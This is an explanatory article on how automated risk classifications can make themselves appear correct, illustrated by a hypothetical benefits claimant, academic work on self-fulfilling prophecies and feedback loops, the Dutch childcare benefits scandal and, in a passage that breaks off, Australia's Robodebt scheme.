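# Self-fulfilling automated classification in welfare, credit, policing and immigration records

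## How a classification can make itself true

Public agencies and lenders use automated systems to sort people into categories such as "likely fraud", "high risk" or "bad credit". Staff then act on the category by, for example, investigating a claim, raising an interest rate or sending a patrol. A classification is self-fulfilling when it helps cause the outcome, or the record of the outcome, that people later take as proof that it was right. Sociologists have studied self-fulfilling beliefs since the 1940s, and philosophers and computer scientists have since applied the idea to automated prediction. Even a one-line rule that flags every claim where two income figures disagree can have the same effect as a statistical model with hundreds of inputs.

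### One flag, three routes

Ruth, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time and receives a housing benefit that depends on her earnings. The benefits agency's software marks her claim "high risk", meaning that it probably contains an error or a false statement, but the claim is correct.

The agency freezes Ruth's payments while it investigates. She falls behind on the rent, loses the flat and moves in with her brother, and in the upheaval she reports the new address three weeks late. Her claim is now incorrect, as the software predicted, but it would have stayed correct if the agency had kept paying. This is the causal route, in which the classification changes a person's circumstances and so makes the predicted outcome more likely. The arrears alone would have confirmed a prediction that Ruth was a bad payer, but the prediction about incorrect claims came true only because she also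 reported her move late. It is easy to show that a label did harm without showing that the harm was the predicted outcome.

Now suppose the payments continue, but an officer checks every later change in Ruth's file. Within a year the officer finds a small overpayment from a week in which she worked an extra shift. Her neighbour, whose hours vary just as much, had the same overpayment, but nobody checked for it. On this detection route, the agency finds more in Ruth's file because it searches there more, even though she behaves exactly as she would have without the flag.

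The record route requires even less. The flag triggers a letter asking for proof of earnings, the letter goes to an old address, and after thirty days without a reply the software closes the case under the code "claim incorrect". No one has established what Ruth earned, but an analyst who later counts how many high-risk claims turned out to be wrong will include hers. The case counts as self-fulfilling only if the flag triggered the letter. If the agency sent the same letter to every claimant, the thirty-day default would produce false entries in flagged and unflagged files alike, and would not make the flags look more accurate.

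A risk score is a number that ranks people by how likely some outcome is, and a flag is often a score above a cut-off. In the simplest systems, an official writes the scoring rule. In machine learning, software derives the rule from training data, which are past cases with their details and recorded outcomes. The software's only evidence of each outcome is what the file records, which in Ruth's case is "claim incorrect". Retraining means repeating the procedure with newer cases added. If Ruth's file is among them, other part-time cleaners with irregular hours may score a little higher next year.

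### The idea before the software

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his definition, it begins as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". His example was a solvent bank that collapses because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the collapse as proof, which is why Merton wrote of a "reign of error".

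Merton's main subject was racial prejudice, for which he had better evidence than a parable. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers did take work from employers whose staff were on strike. But Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since abandoned this belief and admitted Black workers.

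Biggs (2011), in the review *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, argues that a prophecy counts as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The alternative explanation is that the belief simply followed the facts, and this fits some of the most famous examples well. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic in which Merton set his parable, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In schools, experimenters have told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, these pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, enough to put 63% of them above the median of the other pupils. Outside the experiments, teachers' expectations mostly matched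 pupils' earlier results. In data from Michigan schools, however, expectations had a much larger effect than average on African American pupils, for whom moving from the lowest to the highest expectation predicted a rise in grade from C to B+.

Biggs also requires that reality change. If only the observer's impression changes, he calls it confirmation bias and excludes it. On that definition Ruth's late notice counts, but the extra checks and the unanswered letter do not. The philosophers King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, use a broader definition. For them, a prediction is self-fulfilling if someone finds it credible enough to use, and its use brings about the predicted outcome by affecting a system sensitive to it. They call this sensitivity substantive when, for example, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well sets harder work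 and the pupil learns more. They call it interpretive when the teacher marks the same essay more generously, because only the measure of success has changed. The causal route is substantive, and the detection and record routes are interpretive.

The wider definition fits public agencies better because they act on their files. Someone who receives a debt notice based on a false entry must still pay or contest it. But the routes require such different evidence that they should be treated separately.

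King and Mertens also drop Merton's requirement that the belief start out false. Suppose Ruth would have moved and reported it late anyway, because her landlord was about to sell the flat. The freeze still produced the outcome, much as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. So tracing an incorrect claim back to a flag does not show that there would have been fewer incorrect claims without the flags. Showing that requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

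### What is wrong with a prediction that comes true

Most complaints about self-fulfilling scores concern harm, such as the loss of money or a home. King and Mertens point out that this leaves the self-fulfilment itself unexplained, since one can object to the harm without mentioning prophecy. Their own objection starts from what they call a process mistake, which is to treat something as independent of one's work when one's work influences it. The analysts who build the score regard Ruth's riskiness as a fact about her that they can forecast, and the officers who freeze her payments regard the score as information about her. If asked to justify the arrears, the analysts will sincerely answer that they only made a prediction, and the officers will answer that they only relied on one. Separating the two teams, as some management advice recommends, makes the connection between the score and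 the arrears harder for anyone to notice.

Self-fulfilling errors are also hard to detect. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots, at a time when a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. They record extra crime there, and after a month the captain is pleased with the software. The other captain rotates different officers through the hotspots without adding any, finds no more crime there than elsewhere, and begins to ask what has gone wrong. King and Mertens call cases like the first captain's "errors without error signals". The usual way to check a predictive system is to compare its predictions with what happened, but here the predictions look accurate because the extra officers sent in response to them recorded more crime. Each apparent success then gives staff another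 reason to rely on the system. This thought experiment shows that accuracy figures can mislead in this way, but not how often they do.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling even when everyone involved understands how it affects the outcome. King and Mertens describe doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. The doctors know how their prognosis is connected to the death, but they can no longer find out whether it was right. If a series of such deaths makes them more confident in the test they used, they are treating missing evidence as evidence that the test works.

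Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that people usually want predictions of high risk to defeat themselves and predictions of low risk to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on performative prediction (the mathematical study of predictions that change the data used to judge them), describes a model that predicts a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital. Staff arrange extra care and the patient stays out of hospital, so the prediction defeats itself. In Zezulka and Genin's example, a prediction of high risk instead fulfils itself. An employment office scores newly jobless people for their risk of long-term unemployment and, to save money, withholds its best training courses from those at high risk. They stay unemployed, which makes the scores look accurate. In Swiss administrative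 data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

### Plain error and copied bias

If an officer opens Ruth's file, finds it in order and writes that down, the flag was wrong and the agency has evidence of its mistake.

A classification can fulfil itself only if someone acts on it, which distinguishes this problem from bias copied from old data. Suppose that investigators used to pursue cleaners more often than office managers, and that the agency trains a model on their files. The model will give cleaners higher scores even if nobody reads them. Both problems can occur in one system, where old bias determines who is flagged and the flag then leads to new files that seem to justify it. But the captains' hotspots were random, so a self-fulfilling classification can begin without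 bias, and an audit that tests only for discrimination could miss it. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that research on algorithmic fairness has given considerable attention to bias and discrimination but little to predictions that shape their own outcomes.

### Where the routes enter a decision system

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as a series of stages. A person comes forward from the population. Nobody observes the person's real characteristics directly, so the agency uses measured details, called features, and later a recorded outcome as stand-ins. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a cut-off turns the prediction into a decision. The case may then join the training data. A feedback loop exists when the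 decision alters one of the other stages, and the paper distinguishes five such loops.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example at Ruth's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People in Ruth's position stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | The freeze costs Ruth a settled home |
| Feature | The measured details | "Previously investigated" appears in her file and raises her next score |
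| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | She reports her move late because of the freeze |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Only claims that officers checked supply outcomes |

The causal route corresponds to the individual and outcome loops described by Pagan and colleagues. The detection route corresponds mainly to their ML model loop. Their examples of that loop are a lender that learns about repayment only from people who received a loan and police software that registers crime only where police patrol. The record route fits their scheme least well, because they define an outcome loop as one that changes what happens, and the thirty-day default changes only the entry in the record. It fits best at the point where an outcome becomes data, which is where they place measurement bias, meaning that a recorded proxy diverges from what it stands for.

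A loop also requires that the result go back into the system, for instance through retraining. A fixed rule that nobody retrains can fulfil itself on Ruth and thousands of others without a loop in this sense. Loops can reduce errors as well as increase them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends content to two groups of users. In one run, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, and data from its own recommendations gradually corrected the error. In another, each recommendation shifted the chance of a click by 20%. The model started out unbiased but ended up overestimating the keener group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and underestimating the other's by as much. The numbers are invented, but they show that we can conclude very little from the presence of a loop until someone has measured its effect.

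### Counting what the agency finds

Simple arithmetic explains the detection route. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claims, 10% of which contain an error. If the agency randomly reviews 400 claims from group A and 100 from group B, it will find on average 40 errors in A and 10 in B.

Group A has four times as many recorded errors as group B, but the error rate among reviewed claims is 10% in both groups. The totals mislead only if the reader ignores how many claims the agency reviewed in each group. The same mistake can enter a model's training data. If the agency trains a model on all 2,000 claims and enters every unreviewed claim as correct, the data will show an error rate of 4% in A and 1% in B. If it trains the model on only the 500 reviewed claims, the false difference disappears.

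Dividing by the number of reviews works here because the agency chose which claims to review at random. When officers pick claims that look suspicious, the reviewed claims no longer represent the rest, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Getting the rates right also does not make the consequences equal. In group A, 40 people must answer for their errors and 60 errors go unnoticed, compared with 10 and 90 in group B.

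### What would count as evidence

Anyone who calls a classification self-fulfilling is making a claim about causes and should say which route they mean, because each route leaves different traces. For the causal route, the best evidence compares similar people whom the agency treated differently. Biggs lists the usual ways to get such evidence: experiments, accidents that reveal a belief to have been false, and data that follow the same people over time. The detection route requires the number of checks as well as the number of findings, and preferably a random audit sample, in which cases are chosen by chance regardless of their score. For the record route, someone has to find out what the code in the file means and whether an official established the fact or the software assumed it.

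There may be other explanations. Ruth may have been in financial trouble before the flag, and the software may have detected the signs correctly. One group's claims may contain more errors because its benefit rules are harder to follow. If the evidence cannot separate such explanations from the effect of the flag, self-fulfilment remains an allegation, however plausible the mechanism or serious the harm.

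## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of deliberate childcare benefit fraud between 2012 and 2018. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, often because of simple administrative errors, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority used a risk-detection algorithm that learned from its users' decisions, which could have made its scores self-fulfilling. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes the policy as "based on a risk-detection algorithm", but parents also came under investigation in several other ways, and much of the damage came from a strict reading of the law that was unrelated to software.

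The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits division, Toeslagen, paid in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care. It calculated the final amount after the year ended, so even parents who had estimated honestly could owe money.

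### From application to training data

On 8 December 2021, state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen sent parliament a letter explaining how the system handled claims (Ministerie van Financiën, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)*, 2021).

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen selected claims by running its risk classification model once a month over new applications for childcare and housing benefit and over changes to existing ones, such as an added day of nursery care. The model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it was incorrect. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2, according to PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), which Toeslagen commissioned.

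Analysts and enforcement staff chose which details to give the machine-learning software, which looked for combinations associated with errors. Van Huffelen gave the example of two people registered at one address, who could be a single parent and a child or two adults without children. Two adults without children would be odd in a claim for childcare, so the model combined the number of people at the address with the number of children there. Because the details interacted and their weights changed as staff added new examples, she wrote, it was impossible to say how much any single detail had affected the scores over the years.

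If the mother's score was among the highest that month, her claim went to a reviewer, and she had to wait for the change and the resulting payment. The number of claims under review depended on how many staff were available. Reviewers saw neither the score nor the reasons for it, but they knew these claims had scored high. Several employees told PwC that reviewers may have searched the documents extra carefully to confirm the score.

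The reviewer could approve the claim at once or ask for proof of the mother's working hours and her own contribution to the fees. Until October 2019, Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid part of the contribution could void the whole claim. It then stopped the benefit, reclaimed what it had already paid, or did both. A mother who had paid all but €40 of her share, for care her child had received, could end up with an "incorrect" claim on file and a debt for the full amount.

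Staff regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect claims to the training data. According to PwC, this was partly meant to teach the model which claims had wrongly received a high score, so retraining could reduce errors as well as reinforce them. Whether it did depended on the reviewers' verdicts. If staff added the mother's claim as "incorrect", later parents who resembled her would tend to score higher. A neighbour with the same €40 shortfall but a low score would have kept her benefit, at least until the annual settlement, and her claim would not have been added as an incorrect example. The score determined which of the two claims the agency examined (the detection route), and the label "incorrect" did not distinguish a €40 shortfall from an invented child (the record route).

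### What the hit rate can and cannot tell

The model sent 92,882 claims to reviewers between 2014 and 2019. PwC counted what happened to them.

| Claims selected for a high score, 2014–2019 | Childcare benefit | Housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Amount lowered | 16,336 (63%) | 45,255 (68%) |
| Amount raised | 1,814 (7%) | 4,115 (6%) |
| Person entered in the fraud register | 1,208 (5%) | 515 (1%) |
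| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 2,751 (11%) | 599 (1%) |

PwC presents the lowered amounts as a success because Toeslagen spared more than 60,000 people a later demand for repayment. This must be right for some of them. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), state secretary Aukje de Vries gave the example of someone who claims housing benefit for a home that does not qualify. Stopping that benefit is justified however the agency found the claim. But the 16,336 lowered childcare claims may include any number of parents who were €40 short, and the totals do not distinguish those cases from real overpayments. De Vries announced that Toeslagen would examine a sample of files to explain the outcomes.

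A hit rate of 63% also does not show that the model worked, because nobody knows what reviewers would have found in randomly chosen claims. In 2015 Toeslagen began work on a "Green Lane", a fast track for claims with low scores, and sampled these claims to check that the scores were reliable. The legal standard required 95% certainty that no more than 1 to 1.5% of claims contained errors. Toeslagen gave up in 2016 because the sampling took too much work. Even if it had continued, the results could not have been compared fairly with the 63%, because staff asked the people in these samples for no documents. They judged the claims on information that the office could already consult, so they would probably not have noticed a missing €40.

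### The register, the watch list and the tick

The fraud register was a separate database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening or FSV, in which staff entered suspicions and tips by hand. It also held ordinary requests for information. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined what had happened to the 9,084 people whom Toeslagen registered between 2014 and 2019. It reconstructed a sample of 450 files, each from about ten computer systems, and extrapolated the results to the whole group. It did not assess whether any suspicion was justified, so most of its figures are estimates of how Toeslagen treated people, not of how many had committed fraud.

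About half of the people in the register, 4,343, were also on a watch list, the *toezichtlijst*. A reviewer checked every application they made and every change they reported, whatever the model's score. They stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Staff often added people to the watch list on the same day they entered them in the register, and PwC found very little in the files about why this was necessary. Around 200 people were on the list because of an information request, a category that included asking a question and reporting identity fraud.

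Toeslagen concluded that about 1,200 of the 9,084 people had received their benefits lawfully, but about 400 of them remained under heightened supervision. Staff removed the register entries of only 21 people. In the early years, some 4,500 tax authority employees could read the register.

In about 5,800 cases the conclusion went against the claimant. PwC found no case report for 68% of these, or roughly 4,000 people. The missing reports matter because many of the existing ones showed that staff had revised the original verdict in the claimant's favour. Some of the 4,000 might also have had a better outcome if someone had written down the reasons and had a colleague check them. Of the roughly 2,300 people who sent in evidence, about 500 never received a reply. PwC suspected that the true number was higher, because some people said they had sent documents that Toeslagen's systems had no record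 of.

Toeslagen also stopped some people's benefits on the day it registered them. In about 250 cases it did so without any investigation of its own, and PwC thought it likely that these people got into financial difficulty. The causal route would begin with this kind of harm from a classification. But PwC did not examine whether losing the money led anyone to make an incorrect claim later, so the evidence does not show that the suspicion fulfilled itself in this way.

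Toeslagen ticked "1x1" in the register for 4,108 people to show that there was a sign of possible fraud and that a special team should collect any debt. The collection department misread the tick as proof of fraud, a step that involved no model. People with proven fraud could not have a personal payment plan or a voluntary debt settlement, and had to repay within 24 months whatever their income. About 1,000 people with the tick were refused a plan or settlement. PwC thought it realistic that the tick was the reason in a number of these cases, but could not establish how many, because the department may have had other reasons.

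The label "intent or gross negligence" also blocked a payment plan. According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen gave it by default, without checking, to people whom it had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000. The Ministerie van Financiën has conceded that staff often gave the label on too little evidence, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount. The debt was large because Toeslagen had voided the whole claim. Being €40 short could by itself leave a mother owing several thousand euros, and the agency would then treat the size of its own demand as a sign of bad faith.

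### Was it a closed loop?

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe apply an engineering method for analysing accidents in complex systems. They identify the misread tick as one cause and the lack of coordination between departments, which entered and updated suspicions by different standards, as another. The third is a runaway feedback loop through the watch list, which they call a "closed-loop process". People on the list received more checks, which raised the chance of a finding of fraud, correct or not, and data from the list was used to train the risk models until 2019. Amnesty describes a similar danger. Claims scored higher the more they resembled earlier claims that officials had judged incorrect, and a system that keeps learning this way may amplify any prejudice in those judgments.

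Van Huffelen stressed on the government's behalf that a member of staff, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. This is true and matters when assigning responsibility, but the loop remains because it operates through the staff's decisions. The reviewers were also not neutral in identifying errors. Amnesty points out that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

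She also wrote that the fraud register had no automatic connection to the model, and that Toeslagen had used cases from the register's predecessor as training examples only when it built the model in 2013. But the same letter confirms the central part of the critics' account. Throughout the model's use, Toeslagen trained it on reviewers' conclusions about people on the watch list, which included about half of the people in the register. So a suspicion that an employee had typed into the register could still reach the model through the checks that the suspicion led to.

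Van Huffelen's third point to parliament was that the model had played no part in group investigations, known as CAF cases after the tax authority's team for tackling "facilitators". In these cases, officials suspected someone of organising fraud, often a childcare provider, and then examined the parents who used that provider. PwC's later study found that the model had played a part. In 41 of the 79 preliminary scans that PwC received, staff had looked up the scores of the people involved, more than 9,000 in all. The scores contributed to the decision to launch three investigations, and staff gave them as a reason for proposing two more, at least one of which went ahead. In two investigations, Toeslagen chose people who met at least two of six criteria. These included a high score, an entry in the fraud register and a connection to an earlier fraud case, so a person could be investigated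 because of two earlier suspicions, without any new fact.

The critics are right that the loop existed, but "runaway" overstates it. A runaway process accelerates, and the number of claims the model sent for review rose until 2017 and then fell because Toeslagen had fewer staff to review them. The loop could change who was reviewed, but staffing limited how many people were. Enbergs and colleagues also write that risk models flagged the people on the watch list, whereas in the official account being on the list was enough by itself. Neither they nor Amnesty measured how much the list changed anyone's score. That would require retraining the model without the verdicts on listed people and seeing how the ranking changed.

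### How much of the harm came from the model

Nobody has established how many people the tax authority wrongly labelled as fraudsters after the model selected their claims. The model selected 26,054 childcare claims and the authority wrongly labelled about 26,000 people, but the similarity is a coincidence, and most of the selected claims did not lead to a fraud label.

The 2,751 childcare claims that later received the "intent or gross negligence" label are a better starting point. If every label was wrong, belonged to a different person and resulted from the model's selection, they would equal about a tenth of the 26,000. This is a rough guide, since the periods differ and a parent could suffer badly without the label. PwC could not tell whether the labels concerned the debts that arose from the model's selections. The link to the fraud register is just as uncertain, because people could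 enter it for other reasons.

Other parents came under investigation through tips, the watch list, themed checks, group investigations or a simple rule that picked out very large payments. Toeslagen gave PwC documents on 142 group investigations, and PwC identified at most seven in which the scores had helped to start the case or choose the people. PwC warned that it could not trace all uses of the scores, because Toeslagen had kept no record of informal requests and PwC did not search individual employees' mailboxes.

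The mother in the example lost her benefit because the model selected her claim and because Toeslagen's strict rule voided claims over small shortfalls. She might never have come under review without the model, and the review would have cost her only about €40 if the rule had been less strict. Since both were necessary, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the damage. The strict rule also ruined people whom the model never selected. In its 2021 study, PwC found dozens of different procedures for similar cases and concluded that the root cause was Toeslagen's unpredictable way of handling suspicions, rather than the fraud register. Amnesty also states that it does not attribute all of the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes.

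### Income and nationality

The model gave people with low incomes a higher risk score and people with high incomes a lower one. The tax authority acknowledged that it had used income as an indicator since at least March 2016, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, which summarised an investigation by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL.

Low earners might really have made more errors, for instance because their hours changed more often. They also had more chances to be selected, because the model scored only new claims and changes, and parents with irregular work have more changes to report. When a claim was voided, the same error left low earners with a larger debt, because the benefit covered a larger share of their childcare costs. A larger debt was more likely to bring the label of intent or gross negligence. A count of these labels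 would therefore have shown more apparent fraud among the poor, even if poor and rich parents had made identical mistakes.

In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority established that the model used a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. It added that the regulator had not found that officials stopped benefits because of nationality, and that the model contained no data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty replied that its complaint was that people without Dutch citizenship were more likely to face a review, with no objective justification. It said it had never accused individual reviewers of choosing people by nationality. Amnesty's argument is stronger on this point, because the government's replies mostly concern what happened after people were selected.

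Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Such a search can find errors only among Ghanaians. The tax authority has admitted scrutinising 11,000 people more closely because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

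It is harder to say whether nationality became a self-fulfilling category inside the model. In November 2019 an advisory committee asked for an analysis of the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of that year, and people with certain characteristics were overrepresented among them. Van Huffelen cautioned that a high score did not always lead to a review, and promised an analysis of the claims that staff had reviewed. That analysis would show whom the model selected, but only a random audit sample could have shown whether these people's claims contained more errors than other people's.

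### Early warnings and a slow response

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, warned in 2013 that debt collection was harming vulnerable people. In a second report in 2015, the Ombudsman called on Toeslagen to consider individual circumstances. A third report, in August 2017, covered the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families whose childcare benefit Toeslagen had stopped. Three other public bodies, including the Court of Audit, warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. These warnings were about debts and repayments, as Bouwmeester and Amnesty describe them, and the public knew almost nothing about the model.

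In 2013, reports that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register and claim benefits caused an uproar. Toeslagen rushed the risk model into use in response to demands from parliament, and within six months of the debate on the affair both chambers had unanimously passed a tougher law against benefit fraud. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had warned that the law would weaken claimants' legal certainty and access to justice. The state secretary of finance had warned that it could hurt innocent people, but most members of parliament responded by asking for stricter rules. When a few members later tried to find out what was going wrong, the cabinet often withheld documents, saying they contained officials' "personal opinions on policy".

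The courts took even longer to change course. For years the Council of State held that the law required Toeslagen to reclaim the full amount, and it overruled lower courts that took a milder view. On 23 October 2019 it reversed itself and found that the law had allowed proportionate decisions. Bouwmeester argues that the earlier judgments had encouraged the tax authority to persist. Those judgments also kept appeal results from revealing that the training data were misleading. An analyst who compared the reviewers' verdicts with the results of appeals would have seen the highest court apparently confirm that the "incorrect" claims were incorrect.

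A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, blamed the cabinet, parliament, government agencies and the courts. It also criticised journalists for exaggerating the Bulgarian fraud. Its members thought another scandal could happen at any moment, because the patterns behind this one had not changed.

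### Compensation in late 2026

After the first inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By early 2026 it had nearly finished deciding who qualified, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a copy of the official progress report. Most of the remaining work concerns parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment. They can claim through the government's MijnHerstel scheme or through the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up.

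The foundation is the bottleneck, completing about 300 cases a month when it would need to complete at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, as the government intends, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). State secretary Sandra Palmen has appointed a task force to speed it up. In the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) put the wait before the foundation takes up a claim at 180 days. In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill with clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support to parents. The bill would also align the terms for parents abroad with those for parents in the Netherlands, Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

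Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for actual victims. The ministry will not reclaim the compensation. If the sources are right, the number of people compensated is a poor measure of how many the scandal harmed, and researchers studying the effects of the fraud labels will have to go back to the original files.

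Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. It is unknown how many would have stayed with their parents if Toeslagen had acted properly. The government had promised to review all of these children's files, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for the time being. In a judgment published on 25 November, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, in a case the children had brought themselves. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling.

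## Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare benefits that it thought it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had declared to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software estimated their fortnightly income and calculated a debt from the estimate. It applied fixed rules to past payments and did not use machine learning or predict future payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the automation as "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

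Robodebt had no feedback loop like the one in the Dutch benefits system, because no model learned from the debts. But it is a purer example of the record route, because the government recorded its own estimate as a debt unless the person disproved it. The classification could not come true by the causal route, since nothing people did after receiving a letter in 2016 could change what they had earned in 2011.

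### Turning a year's pay into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help during periods when they earn nothing. But employers reported a single total to the tax office and a period of employment that could be as vague as the whole financial year. Income averaging divides that total equally among the fortnights in the period.

Suppose a claimant named Owen earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights), then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13, when he has no income. He declares all of this correctly. His employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $1,000 for every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100.

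| Per fortnight | While Owen works | While Owen claims |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | No claim | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to $5,850, although Centrelink paid Owen exactly what the law allowed. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, added a 10% penalty, so it would have demanded $6,435.

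If Owen's employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the same division would have given $2,000 for each working fortnight and no debt. Exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose pay varied within the job. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford writes that students were especially at risk because the Australian tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

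Averaging can also favour the claimant. At the rates in the example, someone who drew benefit all year and hid earnings of $200 in half the fortnights would average $100 and appear to owe nothing. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. That finding should have ruled out averaging as the sole proof of a debt, although it does not measure how large the differences were or whom they favoured.

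### Silence, agreement and lost payslips

Human Services had compared its data with the tax office's for years, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files most likely to contain a large overpayment and asked the claimant and, if necessary, the employer for details. They seldom relied on averaging, and usually only when the claimant agreed that it matched their real pay. Under Robodebt, the employer's total became the main evidence and claimants had to disprove the debt, as the Commission explained in the overview of its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

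The department had good reason to expect that most people would not manage this. In pilots with 2,600 people in 2015, about 60% did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but did not send it.

Many people never saw the letters. The department sent them to the postal addresses and online accounts in its records, which former claimants might have abandoned years earlier. Others did not understand what they had to do, or believed their dealings with Centrelink were over. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

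Replying could also lead to a debt. If Owen had logged on, he would have seen his employer's name and the figure $26,000, and he would probably have confirmed both, because he did earn that amount in the year. Nobody warned people like him that the software would then spread the confirmed amount over the whole period, including the months without work.

To dispute the debt, people needed payslips that could be five years old, but Centrelink's website had advised keeping them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want former employers to know they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements. The department had legal powers to request pay records from employers,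 but it had designed the scheme to avoid that work.

By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme. Each file contained an exact sum owed, although nobody had established what the person had earned in each fortnight. The department sent letters only to people with a mismatch, so averaging by default made mismatches look like reliable signs of overpayment. It applied the penalty on the further assumption that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report a change in income. A person who did not answer the letter could therefore have both a debt and a breach of the law on their record.

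### From estimate to money

The department deducted the debts of current claimants from their benefits. It expected former claimants to agree to a repayment plan, and if they did not respond it could send private debt collectors or seize their tax refunds. Many people first heard of the debt from a collector. The collectors worked on commission, and the department gave them more time on a debt if they had already recovered part of it. From 2017 the government could also stop some debtors from leaving the country, and it could pursue debts of any age because parliament had abolished the six-year limit.

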